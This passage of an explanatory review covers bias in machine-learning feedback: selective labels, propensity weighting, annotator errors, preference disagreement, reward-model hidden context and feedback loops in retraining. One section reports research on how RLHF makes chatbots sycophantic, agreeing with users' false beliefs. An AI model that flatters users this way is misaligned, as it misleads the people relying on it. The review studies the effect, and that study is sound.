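A model trained on such outcomes estimates a slightly different probability from the one its users want. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) writes it as P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1) instead of P(*Y* | *X*), where *D* = 1 means that the human decision allowed the outcome to happen. Suppose a judge releases defendants with long records only when a relative comes to court and vouches for them, and 90% of those released return for trial. If the data don't record whether a relative vouched for the defendant, the model will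 predict that 90% of all defendants with long records would return.

There may be no data at all for some defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release. A model can still produce a risk score for them, but only by extrapolating from other defendants.

Medical test data has the same problem, because doctors mostly test people who seem ill. In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) note that a doctor may notice a patient's pain but not record it. Two patients with identical records can then have different risks, and the one at higher risk is more likely to be tested. Developers sometimes make this worse by recording untested patients as healthy, which is like counting a user's silence as approval. Chang and Wiens cite evidence that doctors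 undertest women for cardiovascular disease. A model trained on such records may recommend testing women even less often.

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a new system would be an improvement, because the data for the comparison come from the decisions that the new system is supposed to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

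When the model makes the decision itself, its mistakes can stay hidden permanently. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) prove in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that a model that keeps retraining on one-sided feedback may never recover from an early error.

A lending example illustrates their proof. A tenth of a lender's applicants belong to a group that has nothing relevant in common with the rest, so loans to other people provide no information about the group. The lender starts with a random set of loans, including 25 to this group, and afterwards lends only when its model predicts a profit. Suppose the average profit on loans to the group is a fifth of the standard deviation of profit between individual loans. The average over 25 loans has a standard error of the same size, so the group has a 16% chance of looking unprofitable through bad luck. If that happens, the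 lender stops lending to the group, so no new loans can correct the estimate, and the loss grows with every good applicant the lender turns away. If the lender had instead overestimated the group's profitability, it would have kept lending, and defaults would have corrected the estimate.

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose approving cases the model is uncertain about, a form of deliberate exploration. A company that only waits for more feedback will keep getting it from the wrong groups.

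Feedback can also contain only one kind of label. Email users report spam but don't confirm good mail, so a filter that called every message spam would agree with every label. The standard training method chooses the model that makes the fewest errors on the examples. *Probably Approximately Precision and Recall Learning* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proves that this method can fail when all the examples are positive, even for very simple kinds of model.

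### Making each correction count for several

A provider that knows how often users report each kind of error can correct for the difference in reporting rates. Users report 30% of missed spam, so each report stands for about 3.3 messages (1/0.3), and 120 reports stand for 400. They rescue 2% of wrongly blocked mail, so each rescue stands for 50 messages, and 6 rescues stand for 300. Missed spam then makes up 57% of the errors, which is its true share.

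This is inverse propensity weighting. If case *i* has the value *Y*ᵢ and receives a label with probability *p*ᵢ, it adds *Y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ to the total when labeled and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is *p*ᵢ × *Y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ = *Y*ᵢ, the same as if every case had a label.

Weights can also repair a training set in which silence counts as approval. The inbox contains 280 unreported spam messages labelled as good, and the provider doesn't know which they are. But if the reported spam is typical of all missed spam, the provider can count each reported message as 3.3 spam messages and minus 2.3 good ones. The inbox then counts as 400 spam messages and 7,700 good ones, which are the true numbers.

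The estimate of 300 wrongly blocked messages is right on average, but it is based on only six rescues. The number of rescues would vary by about 2.4 from one batch of mail to the next, and multiplying by 50 gives the estimate a standard error of about 120. For missed spam the standard error is only 31. Ten times as much mail would cut the standard error for blocked messages from 40% of the estimate to 13%. But weighting doesn't add kinds of message that are missing from the sample. If none of the six rescued messages is an invoice from a foreign supplier, counting each of them 50 times won't teach the filter to recognise one.

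The 2% rescue rate is harder to know. If users rescued only 1% of wrongly blocked mail, the same six rescues would mean 600 lost messages. The provider can't work out the rate from its log of corrections, which contains the messages users rescued but not the ones they missed. It could ask users about randomly chosen messages, but then it might not need the rescues. Asking about 200 of the 1,900 messages in the junk folder would be enough to estimate the number of wrongly blocked messages with a standard error of about 50. All this also assumes that the labels are correct, and that finding a message in the junk folder doesn't itself persuade people that it is spam.

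If nobody opens the junk folder, the propensity is zero and there are no corrections to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that zero or near-zero propensities are normal under selective labels, because the cases experts find easiest to reject never get an outcome. Chang and Wiens make a similar point about medicine, where a patient either has the symptoms that call for a test or doesn't. Very low propensities also lead to huge weights and unstable estimates.

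Weighting also fails when labelling depends on something nobody recorded. Suppose recipients were expecting half of the 300 blocked messages and went looking for some of them, so they rescued 3.8% of that half but only 0.2% of the rest. The overall rate is still 2%, so the estimated total is still 300 on average. But 95% of the rescued messages were expected, so the weighted data represent 285 expected messages and 15 unexpected ones, when there were 150 of each. The provider could fix this with separate weights if it knew which messages people were expecting.

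### What other corrections assume

Where there are no labels, a correction needs another source of information. De-Arteaga and colleagues use experts' decisions, assuming that experts are right when they nearly always make the same decision about a type of case. They studied a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county learns whether a child had to be placed outside the home only if it investigates the report. When a case had less than a 5% chance of investigation, the researchers labelled it as needing no placement.

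On the county's real data, this made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers were rarely so sure that a call needed no investigation. It helped a lot in a second dataset, which the researchers had altered so that the workers' confident rejections were correct. That result shows only that the method works when the experts are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues left cases where experts share misconceptions or biases to later work. The rule also makes sense only if people have looked at the cases they reject, so a mail provider that applied it to a junk folder nobody opens would be treating a lack of corrections as approval.

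Balachandar and colleagues instead use facts about the whole population. They studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, of whom 51% had a mammogram during a ten-year period. Of those tested, 3% were diagnosed with breast cancer. In a model fitted without outside facts, the estimated cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical knowledge. Young women seldom have mammograms, and those who do tend to be at high risk. The researchers then required the average risk across all the women to be 2%, based on published cancer statistics. This constraint implies a risk of about 1% among untested women, and adding it gave a more plausible age trend.

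Some independent evidence supported the results. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, 4.1% of those in the highest-risk fifth developed cancer, compared with 1.6% in the lowest. Balachandar and colleagues also assumed that certain characteristics, such as height, affect a woman's chance of being tested only through her risk. A mail provider might similarly know from a poll what share of the junk folder is wanted mail, without knowing which messages those are.

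One version of their model is equivalent to a correction that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. It has one equation for who gets selected and another for the outcome, and it lets the unexplained parts of the two be correlated. Without further constraints, the answer depends on the assumed mathematical form, including a normal distribution for the unexplained parts. These assumptions are a weak basis for conclusions about people with no recorded outcomes.

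An instrumental variable is a factor that changes the chance of a label but has no other connection with the right answer. For example, if a mail provider reminded a random half of its users to check their junk folder, the extra corrections would come from messages that normally get no label. Researchers use differences between strict and lenient judges similarly. The method provides no direct information about messages that people ignore even after a reminder.

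Expectation-maximization fills in the missing labels by repeated guessing. In Chang and Wiens's version, one model learns to predict illness from the tested patients, and another learns to predict who gets tested. Each untested patient then gets a provisional probability of illness. The illness model retrains on the real and provisional labels together, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. Each round lowers the estimates for untested patients, most strongly for those doctors would usually have tested.

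In the simulated hospital, this method had a median AUC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.815 from training on tested patients alone, but its worst AUC was higher, at 0.768 instead of 0.623. Chang and Wiens also tried it on the records of 5,301 real patients, some of whom developed sepsis, after hiding many of the labels according to invented testing policies. The median AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on all the labels. The method assumes that the recorded characteristics are enough to predict illness, and it can't learn about patients who have no chance of being tested.

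### Recovering a chatbot's quality from its ratings

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tried to estimate the true quality of a chatbot from thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Ratings alone aren't enough, because a company observes only two numbers, the share of answers with a thumbs-up and the share with a thumbs-down, and these depend on three unknowns: the share of answers that are good, how often users rate good answers and how often they rate bad ones. The 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down per 1,000 answers in the earlier example would also come from a chatbot that was right only 29% of the time, if users rated 2.8% of its answers whether good or bad. With a million more ratings, the company would know both shares more precisely but still couldn't tell which of the two chatbots it had.

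The missing piece is *κ*, how many times likelier users are to rate a bad answer than a good one. If *q* is the share of good answers, then

*q*/(1 − *q*) = (thumbs-up/thumbs-down) × *κ*.

With 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, *q* is 29% if *κ* is 1, 50% if it is 2.5 and 80% if it is 10.

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested their solution on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 answers to 5,000 prompts and counted the 62.5% that scored 7 or more as good. They then hid the scores and simulated users. In each topic, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers. Dissatisfied users were more likely to respond, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum.

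The method sorts the conversations into topics, estimates the quality of each and weights the topics by their share of traffic. It also assumes, from rough outside knowledge of how users respond, that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that *κ* is about 2.5, with wide margins around both. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the true 62.5%.

| Maximum *κ* | Plain average | Weighting by topic | With outside knowledge |
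|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract reports an error of 25 to 43 points for the plain average, but the detailed results start at 2.5. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, using outside knowledge made the estimate worse because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. In the other three settings, it helped a great deal, keeping the error between 4 and 13 points. Inverse propensity weighting by topic removed only part of the bias because it can't adjust for differences between satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic.

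A company couldn't have found the best method by comparing how well each one predicted new ratings. A simpler model, which assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, predicted them almost as well, even though its estimate of quality was off by 26 points.

The simulation favoured the method in several ways. The assumed 7% response rate was the midpoint of the simulated range. Users always rated honestly, and they rated 16.7% of answers when the maximum *κ* was 10, compared with the 0.5% to 5% the researchers give for real products. The analysis also left out 49% of the answers because they didn't fit any topic. The only real deployment the paper mentions had an average rating of 34% and a "recovered" quality of 83%, according to an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote.

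It is also unclear where a company would get the outside knowledge. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating it from the feedback records by assuming that about half of all answers are good. *κ* is then roughly the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. But with that value, the formula gives a *q* of 50% whatever the ratings are. They argue that the margins are wide enough to cover the error if true quality is between 30% and 70%. The simulated chatbot, at 62.5%, was within that range, but a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would not be.

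The method's 95% interval was wide enough to contain the true quality in all 50 repetitions of the simulation with a maximum *κ* of 10. In the main run at that setting, about 1,700 ratings gave an interval from 38% to 72%. Judging about 30 randomly chosen answers would give an equally wide interval without assumptions about who responds.

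## Measurements of annotators: how often they err, how much they differ, and who they are

A company that has people judge randomly chosen answers no longer has to worry about who responds, but it still depends on its judges being right. The usual safeguard is to ask several annotators about each case and take the majority answer. Suppose five annotators each sort a message correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

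0.8⁵ + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

With eleven annotators it is almost 99%.

Now suppose a tenth of the messages are fake bank notices that every annotator takes for real. If the annotators do as well as before on the rest, the majority of five is right about 85% of the time (0.9 × 94%), and adding annotators cannot raise that above 90%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about labelling photographs. It also cites a finding that, when categories are hard to tell apart, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

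### Weighting annotators by their error rates

Majority voting gives a careless annotator as much say as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that avoids this. They wanted to recover patients' true answers from the recorded ones, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), and researchers still use the method widely. It estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, such as how often they mark spam as good and how often they mark good mail as spam. It doesn't need any labels known to be correct. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label short videos of people as bored, engaged, confused or frustrated, sets out the steps:

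1. Estimate the most likely label for each case from the annotators' answers.
2. Treat those labels as correct and work out each annotator's error rates.
3. Work out the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, such as a set number of rounds.

The resulting weights can differ a lot. Suppose spam and good mail are equally common. An annotator who is right 95% of the time about both multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by 19 (0.95/0.05), while one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5 (0.6/0.4). The more accurate annotator outweighs seven of the less accurate ones combined, since 1.5⁷ is about 17.

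The key assumption is that annotators' answers are independent of each other once the true label is fixed, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. This assumption fails for the fake bank notices if three of the five annotators always mistake them for good mail. Step 1 then labels the notices as good mail, and step 2 lowers the ratings of the two annotators who spotted the fraud. As a result, the method can give the wrong annotators more weight than a simple vote would. Annotators may share a mistake because they lacked the same knowledge, followed the same bad instruction or saw the same suggestion from a model.

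### How many labels are wrong

Public test sets provide the best measurements of label errors, because anyone can check them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used models to flag improbable labels in ten well-known sets of images, text and sound. They then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers, except in the two datasets with the most flagged examples, where they checked only a sample. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets, and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of doodles. ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, had an estimated error rate of 5.8% across 50,000 labels.

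Those figures are minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the models had accepted. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs also showed objects from several categories, so a single label could be correct but incomplete.

Even this relabelling may contain errors. On a set of difficult photographs where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the new labels with those from an earlier relabelling. Guo found that the new relabelling judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong, the earlier one judged 15.7% wrong, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of photographs.

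Wrong labels are much more common among the cases that models appear to get wrong. Guo found that 11.1% of labels were wrong overall, compared with 28% among photographs that one older classifier missed and 61% among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group missed.

Annotator errors can be more common among corrections than among all labels, because a correction is a case where a person and a model disagree. Suppose an annotator checks every message, and the annotator and the filter are each right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. They disagree about 9.5% of messages, and half of the annotator's corrections are wrong, even though only 5% of all the annotator's labels are. If the filter improves until it is right 99% of the time, 84% of the corrections are wrong. Users who correct a model only when they are sure will be wrong less often, but developers still have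 to check corrections more carefully as the model improves.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 250 questions from four sets used to test language models on physics. Every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at these questions had been graded wrong, but the model was at fault in only 12 of them. In 143, the question or the reference answer was defective, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, often because it was in a different but equivalent form. Experts wrote the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the four sets, but at least 86 of its 202 questions were defective.

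The true number may be higher, because the physicists didn't examine the questions that the model seemed to get right. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes the same limitation in its own audit, which could not detect defects in questions that all the selected models answered "correctly". Like users' corrections, an audit that starts from apparent failures misses errors where the answer seemed correct.

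### Mistakes and differences of taste

The choice between two chatbot replies often has no right answer, unlike the label for a photograph of a snake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies, and they disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of 12,000 pairs, and they disagreed in 24%. Neither count includes pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

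Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 for a newer dataset of 40,476 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, but they also kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. If five annotators tossed coins to choose between two replies, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar answers would produce perfect agreement. The effect is weaker here, because the annotators used a six-point scale and some pairs had only three answers before filtering. Still, the 0.89 measures agreement among the answers that were kept, not among all the answers annotators gave. Dropping contested pairs also creates a selection bias, because a reward model is then trained on fewer of the cases on which users will disagree.

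Agreement between annotators also varies with the task and the people. In *TaP* (2025), three computer science PhD students agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators rated each reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests, and for some pairs the judgements were spread almost evenly over the options.

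To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one for each pair. The most common cause was the length or detail of the replies, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous requests played a part in 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies in 14% and 24%. They concluded that developers are wrong to treat the minority's votes as noise. They also found that standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

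The evidence for why people disagree is weaker than the evidence that they do. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the replies, and when three of them separately classified the same examples, their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6. People also don't always agree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same reply in only 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of those where their first preference had been slight.

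People who expressed their settled preference 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two such people with identical tastes would agree with each other just as rarely. Ten people is a very small sample, but some of what looks like a difference in taste is probably inconsistency, which more votes can average out. Researchers need repeated judgements from the same people to tell the two apart.

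### Who supplies the preferences

If tastes differ, it matters which annotators a company chooses. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which judgements of offensive language varied with people's backgrounds and identities. The company that recruits the annotators may matter too. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on Wang and colleagues' dataset. Those recruited by Scale AI tended to call one reply clearly better, while those recruited by Translated, who judged replies in languages other than English, hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained their annotators differently, although the multilingual requests may also have been easier.

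*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. It covers 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers from 75 countries, including UK and US samples intended to represent the census population. Each of these samples had 300 people and matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, according to a follow-up project, *PRISM-X* (2026). Participants described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave, then wrote their own opening message and rated replies from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

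Letting people write their own messages makes the conversations more realistic but complicates comparisons between groups. If older participants gave lower ratings, they might have had higher standards or asked harder questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a later dataset, Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 shared prompts. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to separate a person's lasting preferences from momentary ones.

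The same paper reports that language models tend to give similar replies to the same prompt, so an annotator who wants a different kind of answer may have no way to vote for it. Community Alignment therefore offered annotators deliberately varied replies. Ordinary users usually see only what the model would have said anyway, so their ratings have the same limitation.

### Paid annotators who use language models

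Paid annotators can save time by having a language model do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at around 30% for another summarisation task. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. The machine-written summaries were good but very similar to one another.

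That similarity makes the majority vote less reliable. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of copying the answer of the same popular model. With five annotators per case, at least three will copy the model in 16% of cases, and any mistake it makes in those cases will become the majority answer. Halving the chance of copying reduces this to under 3%.

Both measurements are from 2023, when models were much weaker, and they cover the use of models to write text. They don't measure how many annotators today ask a model which of two replies is better, a use that leaves fewer traces than a pasted summary. Wang and colleagues prohibited language models in their 2025 project but allowed web searches. A rule alone probably isn't enough, because about half of the use in the 2023 experiment remained even when workers were asked not to use models and faced practical obstacles to doing so.

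### Which users leave ratings

Ordinary users leave few ratings, even when they use a tool for their work. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of records from a coding assistant used inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample had about 6,300 conversations with 36,000 turns. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. That rate is higher than in Meta's chatbot, where 0.1% of messages received hearts, but the Google sample left out people who had made ten requests or fewer.

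The developers reacted much more often in their next message. A language model classified about 7% of turns as negative in tone and 1% as positive. Two of the researchers checked 150 turns by hand and agreed with the model on about three quarters of them. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found this kind of feedback in 454 of 1,000 public chatbot conversations in one collection and 485 of 1,000 in another.

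Those thousands of conversations included only ones in which the user wrote more than once. A user who leaves after one answer, whether bad or perfect, gives no written feedback. In Nam and colleagues' records, negative conversations lasted about ten turns on average, positive ones six and neutral ones four. So typed feedback over-represents long conversations, especially those that went badly.

There is less evidence about how people who leave ratings differ from those who don't. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak. The most common reason respondents gave for never leaving feedback was that they didn't know they could.

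The survey can't show what share of all users leave ratings, because Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and screened other recruits by asking about feedback. Among their respondents, 76% had used the thumbs, and over half of those claimed to do so at least every other time they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% of turns in Google's records, even allowing for the different product and unit of measurement. Cooper and Zafiroglu also didn't compare how frequent and infrequent raters judge the same reply, which would show whether a company could correct for the imbalance by giving more weight to people who seldom respond.

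### When the model cannot see who is judging

Even if every user rated every reply honestly, a reward model would have to combine ratings from people who want different things. Its input usually includes the conversation and the reply but not who judged the reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the judge's income or the instructions the judge was following.

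Standard training on comparisons provably ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to another reply, assuming all pairs are equally likely to be compared. The rule counts how often a reply wins but not how much each win matters to the judge.

Suppose a chatbot can give advice that makes 75% of users better off by 1 unit and the other 25% worse off by 10, or it can give neutral advice that changes nothing. The risky advice has an average value of

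(0.75 × 1) − (0.25 × 10) = −1.75,

so it does harm overall. But if everyone picks the advice that is better for them, it wins 75% of comparisons. The reward model gives it a score 1.1 points higher, because 1/(1 + e^−1.1) is about 75%. The score would be the same if the minority lost 1,000 units instead of 10, and a million more comparisons wouldn't change it.

If people choose less consistently when they care less, their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose people choose each option with the probability given by the reward model's formula. The majority then picks the risky advice 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the risky advice wins 55% of comparisons instead of 75%. That still favours the harmful option, but the neutral advice would win if the majority gained only half a unit. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved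 that comparisons rank options by their true average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The example doesn't meet this condition, because only the risky advice affects different people differently.

A company could also get a different ranking from the same users by changing which replies it shows them. Suppose it adds three poor replies that everyone likes less than the neutral advice, but that the minority still prefers to the risky advice. The risky advice still wins 75% of its comparisons. The neutral advice loses most of its comparisons with the risky advice but wins all the others, so it now ranks first with an average of 81%.

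Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time, but a few may not go to college because they didn't hear about the grants. If low-income students are also less likely to use the chatbot or rate its answers, selection bias makes the problem worse.

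Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Developers can recover it from ratings on a numerical scale if the numbers reflect how much each person gains or loses, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate. Another option is to record the relevant context, so that the chatbot can mention grants to the students who need them. The researchers' own method, which they tested on trained reward models, predicts a range of scores for each reply. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that people may disagree, but they can't use it to decide whose preferences should count for more.

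### When annotators prefer agreement

Annotators also sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with the user to one that corrects a mistake. A model trained on their choices may become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens.

In their analysis, reinforcement learning multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(*βr*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the reply's score and *β* measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a user believes something false and the original model agrees in 20% of its replies. If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every corrective one, the share of agreeing replies rises to 40% when *β* is 1 and to 65% when *β* is 2. If the corrective replies score one point more, the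 share falls to 8% when *β* is 1.

Scores usually vary within each group. When *β* is small, the group with the higher average score becomes more common, but when *β* is large, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing replies score lower on average.

A reward model can favor corrective replies on average even when most annotators prefer agreement, because it converts their choices into log-odds. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs, 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing reply to the corrective one, but in the tenth pair only 1% do. The log-odds of preferring agreement are about 0.4 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, which average slightly below zero. If the reward model fits these choices exactly, corrective replies get a slightly higher average score, and mild training reduces sycophancy.

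Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score for about 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several ordinary replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others, as the theory predicted. The theory assumes unlimited data and ideal training, so it may not predict the size of the effect in a real product.

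Paid annotators often judge replies to other people's questions, while users of a product judge replies to their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the question and judges the reply, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. If they are right, a company that replaced paid annotators with its own users would get a more sycophantic model even if every user rated every reply.

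## Simulations of repeated retraining

Once people act on a model's predictions, its accuracy becomes hard to measure. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient will die, the doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction looks correct, but nobody can find out whether treatment would have worked. Researchers avoid this problem by starting with records from before the model existed and simulating its influence. They change some of the labels according to a rule, retrain the model on the changed labels, and test it on the original ones. This lets them compare its predictions with outcomes it didn't influence, which is rarely possible in a working hospital.

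### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank keeps retraining its model on the resulting data, it is doing what they call repeated risk minimisation:

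*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises E[loss(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* ~ *D*(*θ*ₜ).

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *Z* for a case and its outcome, and *D*(*θ*ₜ) for the distribution of cases when version *t* is in use. Each new version minimizes the average error on data that the previous version helped to produce.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to raise the true risk by half a point. The first model predicts 10%, so the bank charges more and 15% default. The next model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 20%. The model is then right about the loans it influences, although only 10% of the borrowers would default at the standard rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes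 it. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point of true risk, the predictions in this example would keep rising.

A stable model can have a larger error than an unstable one. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises that chance by 0.2 points. The stable prediction is 75%, which equals the true chance. But a prediction of 83% would have a smaller average squared error, because it would raise the true chance to 77% and make the event easier to predict. A developer who looked only at the error would prefer the model that influences people more.

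*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can also settle when a model's influence is strong. Suppose a video would get 10 minutes of viewing on its merits, but the platform promotes videos with high predictions, so each predicted minute adds two real ones. Ordinary retraining would predict 10 minutes, then 30, then 70. A strong enough penalty on large predictions stops this growth. With one such penalty, the prediction settles at 3.3 minutes, or at 6.7 for a video with twice the merit. Both predictions are too low, but they rank the videos correctly.

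That ranking depends on the platform influencing every video equally. If it promoted only one of two equally good videos, the same penalty would give predictions of 3.3 minutes for the promoted video and 2 for the other. Hardt also shows how to estimate the influence from two rounds of retraining. The bank's predictions rose by 5 points and then by 2.5, so each point added to the predicted risk raises the actual risk by half a point. This estimate is valid only if nothing else changes between rounds.

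Even a model that starts out unbiased can drift. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender system in which a recommendation raised the probability of a positive outcome by 20% and the lack of one lowered it by 20%. After about 10,000 steps, the predictions had settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. The model was predicting what users did in response to it rather than what interested them.

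### False alarms that come true

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the hospital example with MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records from Boston. They used 31,269 stays, about 10% of which ended in death. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, they changed the patient's label to "died" with a probability that represented the doctors' trust in the model. Wrong predictions of survival changed no labels, because those patients would have died even with treatment.

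Without this feedback, a model retrained every year did much better than one trained on the earliest records and never updated. With feedback and complete trust, the model that was never updated did better. A hospital that keeps an old model therefore misses changes in patients and treatments, but if it retrains, the new model may reproduce the old one's mistakes.

AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, could fail to show the damage. In a test with 50 updates, it stayed stable while the false-positive rate, the share of survivors wrongly predicted to die, kept rising from its initial 20%. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, but doctors act on whether a score exceeds a threshold. After each update, the researchers reset the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% on the accumulated records. Because some earlier false alarms were recorded as deaths, the real rate was higher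 than 20%.

The choice of training data also affected the results. Retraining on only the past year's records was one of the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had recommended it for adapting quickly to change. Including the original clean records slowed the rise in false alarms.

False alarms also increased more slowly when the simulated doctors followed only 50% to 90% of the model's predictions. In another test, the doctors trusted the model less as its false-positive rate rose, which helped with one type of model but not with another. They judged the model by its false-positive rate on the original training data, which fell for the second type even as its performance on new patients got worse.

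### Why the records look reassuring

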